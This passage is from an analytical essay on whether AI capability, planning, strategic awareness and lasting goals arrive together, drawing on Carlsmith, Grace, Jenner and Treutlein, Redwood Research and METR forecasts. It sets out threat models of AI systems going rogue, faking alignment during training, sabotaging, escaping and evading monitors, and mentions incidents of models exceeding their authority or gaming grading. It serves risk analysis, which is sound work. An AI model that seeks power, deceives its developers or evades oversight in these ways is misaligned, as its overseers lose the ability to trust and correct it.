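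Accidental development is the reason closest to the bundling assumption. A system trained only to predict text might come to plan internally because planning helps it predict, and its developers might not be able to tell. It might also work out strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the people who supplied it. OpenAI's o3 fits this account in one respect, since during training aimed only at capabilities it began to reason about how it would be graded. Training can also produce propensities that nobody intended. For example, GPT-4o argued for enslaving humans after it was trained on examples of insecure code. But those examples caused the change, and there is no comparable case in which greater skill alone gave a model a lasting goal.

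Carlsmith also gives reasons why developers might not build systems with all three properties. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need agentic planning or strategic awareness. Specialised systems may need less of both, and developers who fear the risks may avoid the combination. He says he would be substantially reassured if systems without the three properties could do the same work.

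### Where human psychology could still come in

None of the three reasons depends on human psychology, so the weak link between intelligence and persistence in people doesn't refute them. But someone can still generalize from humans when judging which tasks need which traits. People plan when they write complex software, for example, so it seems obvious that a program that writes software must plan too. Carlsmith thinks such predictions have a poor record. In 2021 it was unclear whether the best StarCraft program or the language models that wrote code did anything like high-level planning, and self-driving cars worked with little understanding of what was happening around them. He warns that AI may involve much less planning and strategic awareness than the human example suggests.

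The prior can also enter through the definition of agentic planning. Carlsmith models it on human planning, such as organising a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. A healthy adult who can plan the trip can usually also remember the plan, keep to it and deal with a cancelled flight. But even people can have some of these abilities without the others, as shown by Shallice and Burgess's patients, who seemed able to form an intention but not to recall it later.

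In the second essay of his later series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith divides the traits more finely. For an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways its developers didn't intend, he gives four conditions on its agency:

- It can make plans, choose between them and carry them out.
- Those plans actually drive its behaviour in the case at hand.
- It behaves consistently enough over time to finish a plan it has started.
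- Its search for plans includes ones that involve going rogue.

He adds two conditions on its motives. The system must care to some extent about what happens in the world, and must care over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into more computers, even if those would help.

Finally, going rogue has to be the better choice from the system's point of view. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who considers stealing $10 million from her company. She might decide against it because she likes her job, dislikes lying or fears getting caught. In a simplified form, a system goes rogue if

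p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S,

where p is its chance of success, A is how much it values the power it would gain, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, F is how much it dislikes failing, and S is how satisfied it is with its best alternative. Suppose A is 10, I is 2, F is 6 and S is 3. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is 1 and the system behaves. With a 90% chance it is 6.6, and the system goes rogue.

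The system's motives are the same in both cases. Greater capability has changed its behaviour only by making success more likely. This link between capability and propensity does not come from human psychology, and it would be hard to detect by testing weaker models. Whether the link appears depends on the numbers. If A were 3, the system would behave well even if success were certain.

Carlsmith thinks that AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motives, and that future systems will meet the rest by default as developers try to build good assistants and employees. He is less sure that going rogue will be the better choice for such systems. He also expects that people could get a great deal of useful work from AI systems that don't meet all the conditions.

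### How much depends on the correlation

A simple calculation shows how much the bundling assumption can matter to an argument like this. Suppose a future system has a 50% chance of passing some dangerous threshold for each of three traits. If the traits follow bell curves and every pair has the same correlation r, the chance that the system passes all three thresholds is

1/8 + 3 arcsin(r) / 4π,

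with the arcsine in radians.

| Link between the traits | Chance of passing all three thresholds |
|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 12.5% |
| Moderate (r = 0.5) | 25% |
| Strong (r = 0.8) | 34.6% |
| Inseparable (r = 1) | 50% |

The formula follows from the standard result for two traits, which is that a system passes both thresholds with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π. Because bell curves are symmetrical, a system is equally likely to pass all three thresholds or fail all three, so the probability for three traits can be calculated from the probability for two.

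Here, a different view of the correlation can raise or lower the risk by at most a factor of four. The effect is much larger when each trait is unlikely. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together, a hundredfold difference. If each has a 90% chance, the figures are 73% and 90%. So the bundling assumption matters most to people who think each dangerous trait is improbable.

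Whether the traits are related also matters more when an argument names more of them. Carlsmith's later essay has seven conditions if the choice to go rogue counts as one. If each had an independent 50% chance, all seven would hold less than 1% of the time. But some of the conditions are clearly related, since a system that can carry out plans is more likely to have plan-driven behaviour. Splitting a trait into pieces and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can make a risk look tiny.

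Choosing r is harder. Benchmark scores typically correlate at above 0.7, but those benchmarks hardly measure strategic awareness or goal-directedness, so they don't justify using 0.7 here. Correlations between people are no better as a guide. The number of systems also matters. If the traits are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one of five separately designed systems passes all three thresholds, about the same as for a single system with inseparable traits. Real systems share training methods and text, so five of them give fewer than five independent chances.

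### How goal-directed would a dangerous system have to be?

Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the degree that customers want may be lower than the degree that causes disaster. Grace (2022) makes this objection to the general argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She describes a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees, from a thermostat to a system that takes every worthwhile opportunity to control the temperature, including buying research and building a mining empire.

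The system at the far end resembles a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes. Such an agent has a reason to gain control of anything that could affect those outcomes. But a system can make an outcome much more likely without behaving like this. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would not tend to look for strange new ways to tidy the house, or to become more single-minded. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents.

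Customers may also prefer AI systems that are not maximisers. If a maximiser does great harm when its goal is slightly wrong, milder versions should cause smaller problems for their users. Employers often choose staff who reliably follow rules over staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its authority more than its predecessor did, fits this argument. It also shows that a developer can unintentionally produce such a model.

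Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered Grace less than two months later in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They drop the idea of a utility maximiser and call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective. On their account, the danger depends on how hard the objective is. A system can drive a car across town in familiar ways, but one that reliably reaches an objective nobody has ever reached has to find new ways of doing so, and many of those would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition makes objectives harder still. For example, once one party uses AI to win an election, the other party needs a system that can win against it.

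Nate Soares replied to Grace on Twitter that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter". He seems to mean that building harmless systems of the kind she describes would not prevent others from building dangerous ones. This is a fair point if there are many developers, since a single dangerous system could be enough. But it assumes that the dangerous systems would be much more powerful than people equipped with the harmless ones, which Grace disputes.

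In Jenner and Treutlein's reply, goal-directedness follows almost automatically from the ability to do very hard things, so there is little question whether the two come together. The open question is how often new routes to hard objectives are harmful. A new proof of a theorem is one such route, and finding it needn't involve manipulating anybody. Jenner and Treutlein accept that safe routes exist, but say that nobody yet knows how to make systems choose them when the objective is hard enough.

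Grace also argues that seizing power makes sense only for a system with long-term goals. A player who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time raising money for chess lessons. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may be little demand for AI that does. Jenner and Treutlein reply that goals a few years ahead would be enough if a system could take power within a year. A very capable system might therefore be dangerous without being unusually far-sighted.

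### Does hard science require the pursuit of goals?

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report, tries to derive goal pursuit from capability. It concerns AI that could do scientific work on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can describe such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance.
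2. The work will run into many different obstacles that nobody has met before.
3. A system can't store a solution to every possible obstacle, so it has to work out solutions as obstacles appear.
4. What the successful solutions have in common is that they lead to the outcome.
5. A system that reliably finds them will therefore behave as if it were choosing its actions to reach the outcome.

The report calls such behaviour approximately consequentialist. The system doesn't have to be perfect at it or use every available means, and it can follow rules such as "don't kill". But the report warns that simple rules give weak protection against a system that searches creatively for ways to succeed. A rule against false statements, for example, still allows it to mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them.

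This argument is better than an appeal to human scientists because it starts from the task. It explains why the abilities to recover from mistakes and persist at an assigned task should improve along with research ability. It doesn't show that the system will want anything after the task ends. A program can search persistently for a proof and stop when it finds one. The report includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among its examples of large scientific projects, but mathematics may need less goal pursuit than the others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can overcome very difficult mathematical obstacles but still fails most freelance projects.

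The Manhattan Project is also a doubtful example of one mind pursuing a goal. About a hundred thousand people worked on it, by Grace's account, and most handled a small part. The organisation pursued the outcome, and much of the planning took place in meetings and memos between people. An AI project could divide the work similarly and leave the overall direction to people. The report's answer is that this would be too slow. Much research involves discovering which fact or skill is missing, and a person who had to understand and approve every such step would slow the system down. If the person approved whatever the system asked for, the system would in effect be directing its own learning. The delay from supervision would therefore push developers towards giving one system more of the traits, which is Carlsmith's argument from usefulness again.

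### Does intelligence bring power?

Accounts of AI danger often begin with humanity's control over other species. People are more intelligent than chimpanzees and decide what happens to them, so something more intelligent than people might decide what happens to people. This argument relies on another pair of traits that occur together in humans, intelligence and power.

Grace argues that human power comes mostly from knowledge, tools and institutions that billions of people built up over time, rather than from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average person in a rich country today can order drinks from across the ocean. Within one society, intelligence brings a fairly modest advantage. Grace cites rough estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ. The Manhattan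 Project still took years, even though John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, worked on it.

On this view, a system somewhat more intelligent than any person would get a larger share of existing technology but wouldn't outdo a whole society. It might also lack property, legal rights and people's trust, and its earnings would probably go to its owners. Grace doesn't think this settles the matter. She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with one another, which could let them quickly gain the real sources of human power.

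Jenner and Treutlein reply that we should consider later systems, not just the first to surpass a person, because people will keep building more capable ones and at some point these will be able to overpower humanity. That may be true, but overpowering humanity will also get harder, because people will have better tools and other AI systems to help them. Soares also replied briefly that ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins from genetic instructions, "show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". He seems to mean that this powerful machinery is already everywhere, and that using it to build new things mainly requires understanding it. The example shows that such machinery is physically possible, but not how far thought alone could get without years of laboratory work.

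### Other threat models

Accounts of AI danger differ in how many traits they need and in whether one system must have them all.

| Threat model | Traits it needs from AI | Must one system have them all? | Is their co-occurrence argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (Carlsmith) | Advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness | No, a team of systems could have them between them | Argued, mainly from usefulness |
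| Deceptive alignment | Recognising training, planning, a goal that outlasts training | Yes | Partly argued, but the link between awareness and a lasting goal is often assumed |
| Misuse in cyberattacks or biology | Advanced capability in one field | No, people supply the rest | Neither, since the account doesn't need it |
| Accidents from inconsistent systems | Enough capability and access to do damage | No | Neither, and a missing trait can raise the risk |
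| Gradual loss of human influence | Competence at many jobs, spread over many systems | No | Neither, since the account doesn't need it |

Deceptive alignment depends most on the traits coming together. It describes a model that behaves well during training because it has worked out that it is in training and that good behaviour will let it pursue a different goal later. This requires the same model to recognise its situation, have the different goal and control its own behaviour. Newer frontier models are better at recognising tests, but no training experiment has shown that models that gain this ability also gain a lasting goal as a result.

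One argument for the link comes from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely. Its *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* suggests that models that reason better without writing their reasoning down are more likely to deceive their developers undetected. Redwood also expects more of these models' ability to come from long reinforcement learning, which it thinks makes bad goals more likely.

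That is the first of the post's three reasons to expect risk to grow with capability. The second is that people will give more capable systems more work, more access and less supervision. The third is that a more capable system is better at sabotage, escape and gaining power if it tries. Neither of these requires capable models to have worse goals than weak ones. Suppose one model in 100 has a harmful goal, however capable the models are. If more capable models get ten times as many chances to act on it and are five times as likely to succeed each time, the expected harm rises about fiftyfold.

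The post also gives rough guesses, which it describes as very uncertain, for when a company takes no special measures against hidden misalignment. AI that tripled the speed of AI research would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. That rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AI that could just about do the research without people. These numbers combine all three ways in which risk grows, so they don't show how much of the increase depends on capable models acquiring bad goals.

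Misuse needs the fewest traits. Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, did not understand its situation in the relevant sense. People chose the target and planned the operation. A model that cannot plan an attack might still supply the one piece of expertise an attacker lacks. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5.2 address this danger.

Accidents can happen because a model lacks certain traits, so a separation between capability and awareness is no reason to worry less about accidents. A model with high error-incoherence fails in ways that are hard to predict. When Anthropic's models gained access to real systems during security tests, they might have stopped if they had better understood their circumstances.

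People could also lose influence gradually without any system seeking power. Jenner and Treutlein describe a slow drift in which people don't notice that results are getting worse. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to systems that each do a limited job well, until people can no longer judge the results or take the decisions back. The danger depends on how much of the economy the systems cover between them. Grace's point about wages weakens this account somewhat, because the systems' owners would still have the money and could spend it on keeping people involved.

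Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks other failures are easier to contain. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but unlike a power-seeking system, it doesn't resist the people cleaning it up. This is a good reason to expect less harm from accidents, but it applies less well to misuse, where the attacker can hide, adapt and resist. But police and intelligence agencies have long experience of stopping people, and one attacker can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

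### Traits from outside the model

A model that lacks a trait can still be part of a larger system that has it, and the larger system does the harm. If people supply the plans and the understanding of the situation, the model needs only advanced capability. In the earlier calculation, the chance of danger then rises from 12.5% back to 50%, the same as if the traits were inseparable.

Software can supply some traits too. A program that keeps prompting a model until the tests pass gives it a kind of persistence. Stored notes make up for a lack of long-term memory, and a few lines in the prompt can describe what the model is and where it is running. Even adding text to the pictures in the box test greatly raised GPT-5's score, without any change to the model. A test of the model alone can therefore greatly underestimate what it can do inside a product.

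The traits can be split among several models. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with four systems. One generates plans, and another predicts how each plan would affect long-term earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and the last breaks the plan into tasks for other systems. None of the four is individually directed at increasing the company's earnings, but the combined system is, by design.

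Suppose each of three systems has a 50% chance of having each of three traits, all independently. The chance that at least one system has all three traits is 33%, and the chance that the systems have all three between them is 67%. If the traits always occurred together, both figures would be 87.5%. The possibility of having some traits without the others therefore lowers the risk much less when systems can work together.

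This wrongly assumes that the parts fit together perfectly. Developers already give their best agents tools and memory, and those agents still fail most freelance projects. Some traits, such as noticing that a plan has stopped making sense, may be hard to add from outside.

Dividing the work also makes it easier to supervise. When one model plans and another acts, people can read the messages between them, block a step or put a person in charge of one part. Planning inside a single model is much harder to inspect. Carlsmith thinks that splitting agents into parts might make them safer, although he applies the same conditions for danger to the whole agent. He also expects companies to feel pressure to remove the people because they will be slower than the systems around them.

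## Which AI forecasts treat intelligence as a single quantity?

Threat models describe what a dangerous AI system would need, and forecasts estimate when such a system might exist. Many forecasts extend a single trend line, which works if the abilities that matter rise together. If they don't, a date that is right for one ability could be wrong by years for another.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

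Writers on AI often describe its progress as a rise through three levels. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one thing well. Artificial general intelligence does most things about as well as a person, and superintelligence far exceeds people at practically everything. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model because it ranks all intelligent beings on one scale. They find it in Ray Kurzweil's account of narrow AI gradually broadening, and in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a machine passes the level of one person, then that of all humanity, and keeps improving.

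Critics object that nobody can build a single scale of intelligence without arbitrary choices. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in office work, while system B scores 60 and 40. With equal weights, A averages 55 and B averages 50. If office work counts twice as much, A averages 43 and B averages 47. No fact about intelligence determines which weights are right. The meaning of "human level" also changes over time, since people stopped treating chess as a mark of high intelligence once machines mastered it.

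Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems" that far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others. Schneider argues that AI need not pass through a humanlike stage on its way to superintelligence, so people who wait for that stage as a warning might be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" and argue that neither a high IQ score nor a silly mistake shows whether a system has the other abilities of a clever person.

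Scores on human mental tests nearly all correlate positively, and moderately. This weakens their claim, which follows the psychologist Howard Gardner, that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. They argue more convincingly that we can't use a correlation within one species to predict what another kind of mind will be like.

The linear model also obscures a distinction in an older argument about runaway progress. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good defined the machine as better at everything, but skill at machine design is enough for this feedback loop, so a savant system could start it. Whether its successors surpassed people at everything would depend on what they were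 designed to do and how far their skills carried over to other tasks.

### What a single index can do

A single number can be useful even if it has no single cause. A price index combines the prices of bread, rent and fuel, and economists use it without believing that one force sets all three. How a score weights different tasks matters less when one model beats another at all of them, as newer models often do. The weighting matters most when people and models are scored on the same scale, because a model can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another.

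Epoch AI's capability index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks used to calculate it, but the lowest correlation is only 0.46. A model's index score therefore predicts most of its benchmark scores fairly well and a few badly. Some of this agreement is automatic because each benchmark contributes to the index.

Epoch AI has also extended the trend to make what it calls a naive forecast. On one version of the scale, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year. If the slope in the index's formula is 1, a gain of that size would raise a score of 50% to about 65%. This method can give definite predictions for benchmarks of known difficulty, but not for a task that no benchmark covers.

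Claims about the speed of AI progress require more than a ranking of models. Suppose an index goes from 0 to 0.6 to 1.2 in two years, so progress looks steady. If we replace each value x with eˣ, the values become 1, 1.8 and 3.3, and progress seems to be accelerating, though the models are in the same order. Two measures can therefore both show that progress has sped up, but by different amounts. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while the length of tasks that models can complete began growing 40% faster that October.

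### The preschooler on the chart

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Its best-known chart shows the growth of computing power behind AI models, and its vertical axis labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler. The line continues to an automated AI researcher or engineer, which is marked with a question mark. Toner calls this "my least favorite Y-axis of all time" and considers the chart the clearest example of someone expecting jaggedness to go away.

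The chart measures inputs to training, but its labels describe school levels and then, further along the line, a job. That progression is natural for a person, because children develop the abilities needed for both over the same years. A 17-year-old who does well at school can also remember last week, notice when they are stuck and learn a summer job. GPT-4 answered many exam questions well but could not store new long-term memories, so a school level is much weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a pupil's.

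Besides relying on computing power, Aschenbrenner expected developers to "unhobble" models, for example by giving them tools and more time to think, and they have roughly done so. His prediction that AI will automate research could still come true on time, since AI companies are working hard on this. Even if it does come true, that would not show that a model with a researcher's skills also has a researcher's other abilities.

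### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same fitted curve. In a simple version of such a curve,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

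where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. Someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised therefore needs a much shorter horizon than the headline figure.

A time horizon is easier to interpret than a school level because it refers to actual tasks. But most are software tasks, which METR chose because success is clear and agents can check their own work. Metavert reports that METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more until January 2026, when it increased the number to 31. Longer tasks also tend to require more expertise, so a rising horizon may partly reflect growing knowledge of software rather than a better ability to sustain long work.

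Extrapolating from software to other work is risky even if the software trend holds, because the other work may start from a shorter horizon and improve more slowly. Suppose a model's software horizon is eight hours and doubles every six months. It reaches 128 hours, about three working weeks, in two years. Suppose the model's horizon for managing a construction project is half an hour. If that also doubles every six months, it reaches 128 hours in four years. If it doubles once a year, it takes eight years.

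Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. That adds uncertainty even for the kinds of work on which the forecasts are best informed.

### From superhuman coding to superhuman research

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI that surpasses the best human programmers and, within months, the best human AI researchers. Research also requires choosing what to study and judging what the results mean, so surpassing researchers takes more than programming ability. The scenario treats the two as separate milestones, with AI programmers shortening the time between them.

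How much they shorten it depends on what slows research down. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)). Even instant coding would only double the speed. Faster coding can partly make up for poor judgement, because a team can try many ideas instead of choosing carefully. But each experiment uses computing power, so the choice of experiment matters more when computing power is scarce.

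In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published a newer forecasting model that represents coding separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. Both improve with the same underlying measure of training progress, but at different rates. A user can therefore make research taste develop late, but further training still improves it.

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, gives a reason to expect AI to develop research taste too. People presumably have it because evolution favoured the skills behind it, and AI has already matched people at other skills that evolution favoured, such as recognising faces and using language. This argument is suggestive, but it doesn't show when AI would develop research taste. Coey adds that science might not be the last human skill AI matches. An AI system might reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what physicists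 knew in 1904 and still be worse at selling business software than the best salesperson.

### The drop-in remote worker

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that can do everything a person does from a home computer, so an employer can hire it without changing anything else. Aschenbrenner's essay popularized the phrase. A forecast of this system is explicitly about a bundle of abilities, since the worker has to do every part of the job. It treats intelligence as a single quantity only if the forecaster uses progress on one ability, such as coding, to predict when the whole bundle will arrive.

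Toner points out that "anything you can do remotely" covers more than it seems to. AI can already build a relationship with one person by text, but it may be much longer before it can run a video call with several people who want different things, or keep a supplier's trust for years. An event planner can do most of the job online but does it better after walking round the venue. She also doubts that the drop-in worker will arrive before companies that reorganise around uneven AI have changed the economy.

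Coey's model of a job shows why human correlations between mental abilities might mislead us about AI risk. He multiplies the quality of each task, so one badly done task spoils the result. In a job with four tasks, suppose a person does each at 0.8, while an AI system does three at 0.99 and one at 0.3. The person's overall quality is about 0.41, and the AI system's is about 0.29.

| Who does the work | Output |
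|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.41 |
| The AI system alone | 0.29 |
| The better of the two on each task | 0.78 |

The AI system is a worse employee than the person, but the two together produce almost twice as much as the person alone. This works only if the employer knows which tasks to hand over and can divide the job cheaply, and some jobs mix the tasks too closely to divide. Even so, a forecast of when AI will become a drop-in worker could be ten years too early while a forecast of large economic effects is right.

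### Every task, or every occupation

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Different researchers answered the two questions, which were both about feasibility rather than adoption.

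Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, whichever abilities one expects to arrive first. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people can do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than 2047, but the forecast puts it 69 years after that.

The wording probably caused much of the gap. "Tasks" may bring to mind short, well-defined exercises, while "occupations" brings to mind a surgeon or a head teacher and everything the job involves. If so, researchers asked about tasks may have overlooked abilities that the question about occupations reminded them of. That would be a sign of bundling, because they would have relied on a general impression of machine ability instead of considering the full list of abilities. But the gap is equally compatible with people giving unreliable answers to any question about the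 distant future, and it isn't evidence about whether abilities are linked in AI systems.

As with the three dangerous traits, the answer for "every task" depends on how closely the abilities are linked. If 100 tasks are independent, a 50% chance that machines can do them all by 2047 requires a 99.3% chance for each, but only 50% if machines master them all at once. Two researchers could therefore give the same date for "every task" and disagree widely about how soon machines will do a typical one.

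Forecasting sites host similar questions on a smaller scale. Metaculus has a long-running question about when a single system will be able to pass a long, adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car, answer expert questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. The date depends on whichever ability comes last. A system might meet every other requirement years before it could build the car, so a change in the forecast might reflect only news about robot hands.

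### One yardstick for a speed limit

Whether to treat intelligence as one quantity or several is now a practical question in the dispute over how to restrain AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, summarises the proposal as requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, which he thinks amounts to having no limits. The proposal also requires a scale for comparing machines with people, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say nobody can build one without arbitrary choices.

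OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token in the text, we take the probability the model gave it. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), and perplexity is e raised to that average. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

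In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge body of text. This is close to Epoch's "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives the rest. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

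In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training, and current auditing methods to become less effective. So he expects one part of situational awareness to increase as prediction improves. Newer frontier models do recognise tests better than older ones, but that evidence is only correlational.

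Davidmanheim's own objection is that tokens differ between models. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 1,400 on a passage. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000, their average losses per token are 1.08 and 0.70, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but developers would still need to agree on the test text.

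A deeper problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress then came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity highly useful as one measure among several.

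Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The figures he gives for OpenAI's models show the most important drawback. The same figures appear in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

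| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan also warns that a developer could make a model's loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

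These figures are strong evidence against relying on perplexity alone. They don't refute the idea of a general factor, since Kaplan uses another single score to show what perplexity misses. The disagreement is partly about which number to use. But Kaplan also wants developers to track how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, separately from overall capability. Measuring evasion separately would take little extra effort if it closely follows overall capability, and could catch a risk that a limit on the overall score would miss if it doesn't.

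### Faster progress, on some kinds of task

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

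Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders can't examine this fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

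AP (2026) introduced the finding without its limit to well-specified tasks, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, keeps the limit and says it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. He also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

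Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan centre their outlook in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) on a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think how soon AI has its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

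METR's finding is compatible with theirs. If the speed of progress doubles on verifiable tasks and stays the same on open-ended ones, the chasm grows faster. But it isn't clear that the chasm is growing everywhere. Freelance projects are more open-ended than mathematics problems, and the best agents' success on them rose sharply in 2026. Researchers could test this view by tracking the same models on both kinds of task over time, with enough room at the top of each scale for scores to keep rising.

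### If abilities arrived years apart

If AI became superhuman at coding and mathematics in 2027, but gained good research judgement only in 2032 and skill at managing people only in 2037, some of these forecasts would fail and others would hardly change.

| Forecast | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's line to an automated researcher | A date based on coding would be about five years too early |
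| Length of software tasks | No change for software, but no basis for dating other work |
| Superhuman coding leading to superhuman research | A slower start, with people still choosing the experiments |
| Drop-in remote worker | Delayed until 2037 or later for jobs that involve managing people |
| Machines able to do every task | Delayed until the last ability arrives |
| New abilities at a given perplexity | Some might appear much later than others, or only after other training |
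| Faster progress on well-specified tasks | No change, since METR measured only those tasks |

Coey's distinction between best-case and worst-case performance helps explain the pattern. An AI's strongest ability determines when it can do a task if one success is enough, as with a proof that a computer can check, but its weakest ability determines this if one failure can ruin the result. He warns that waiting for the weakest ability to reach human level is a poor form of caution, because by then the system will be far better than people at most other things.

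The arrival of one ability could also change when the next one arrives. Superhuman programmers might help people find a way to train research judgement by 2029 instead of 2032. Or companies might invest in the coding tools that already sell well and put off work on harder abilities. A forecast that represents each ability separately can include both possibilities, but it needs evidence about how one ability affects the next. There is still very little such evidence for research judgement.

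## Which reassurances about AI rest on the same assumption?

The assumption that mental traits are bundled can make AI seem safer as well as more dangerous. People who expect abilities to come together may take one missing ability as a sign that an AI lacks the others too, and people who expect goodness to come with intelligence may assume that a clever AI is kind.

### Failing a child's task

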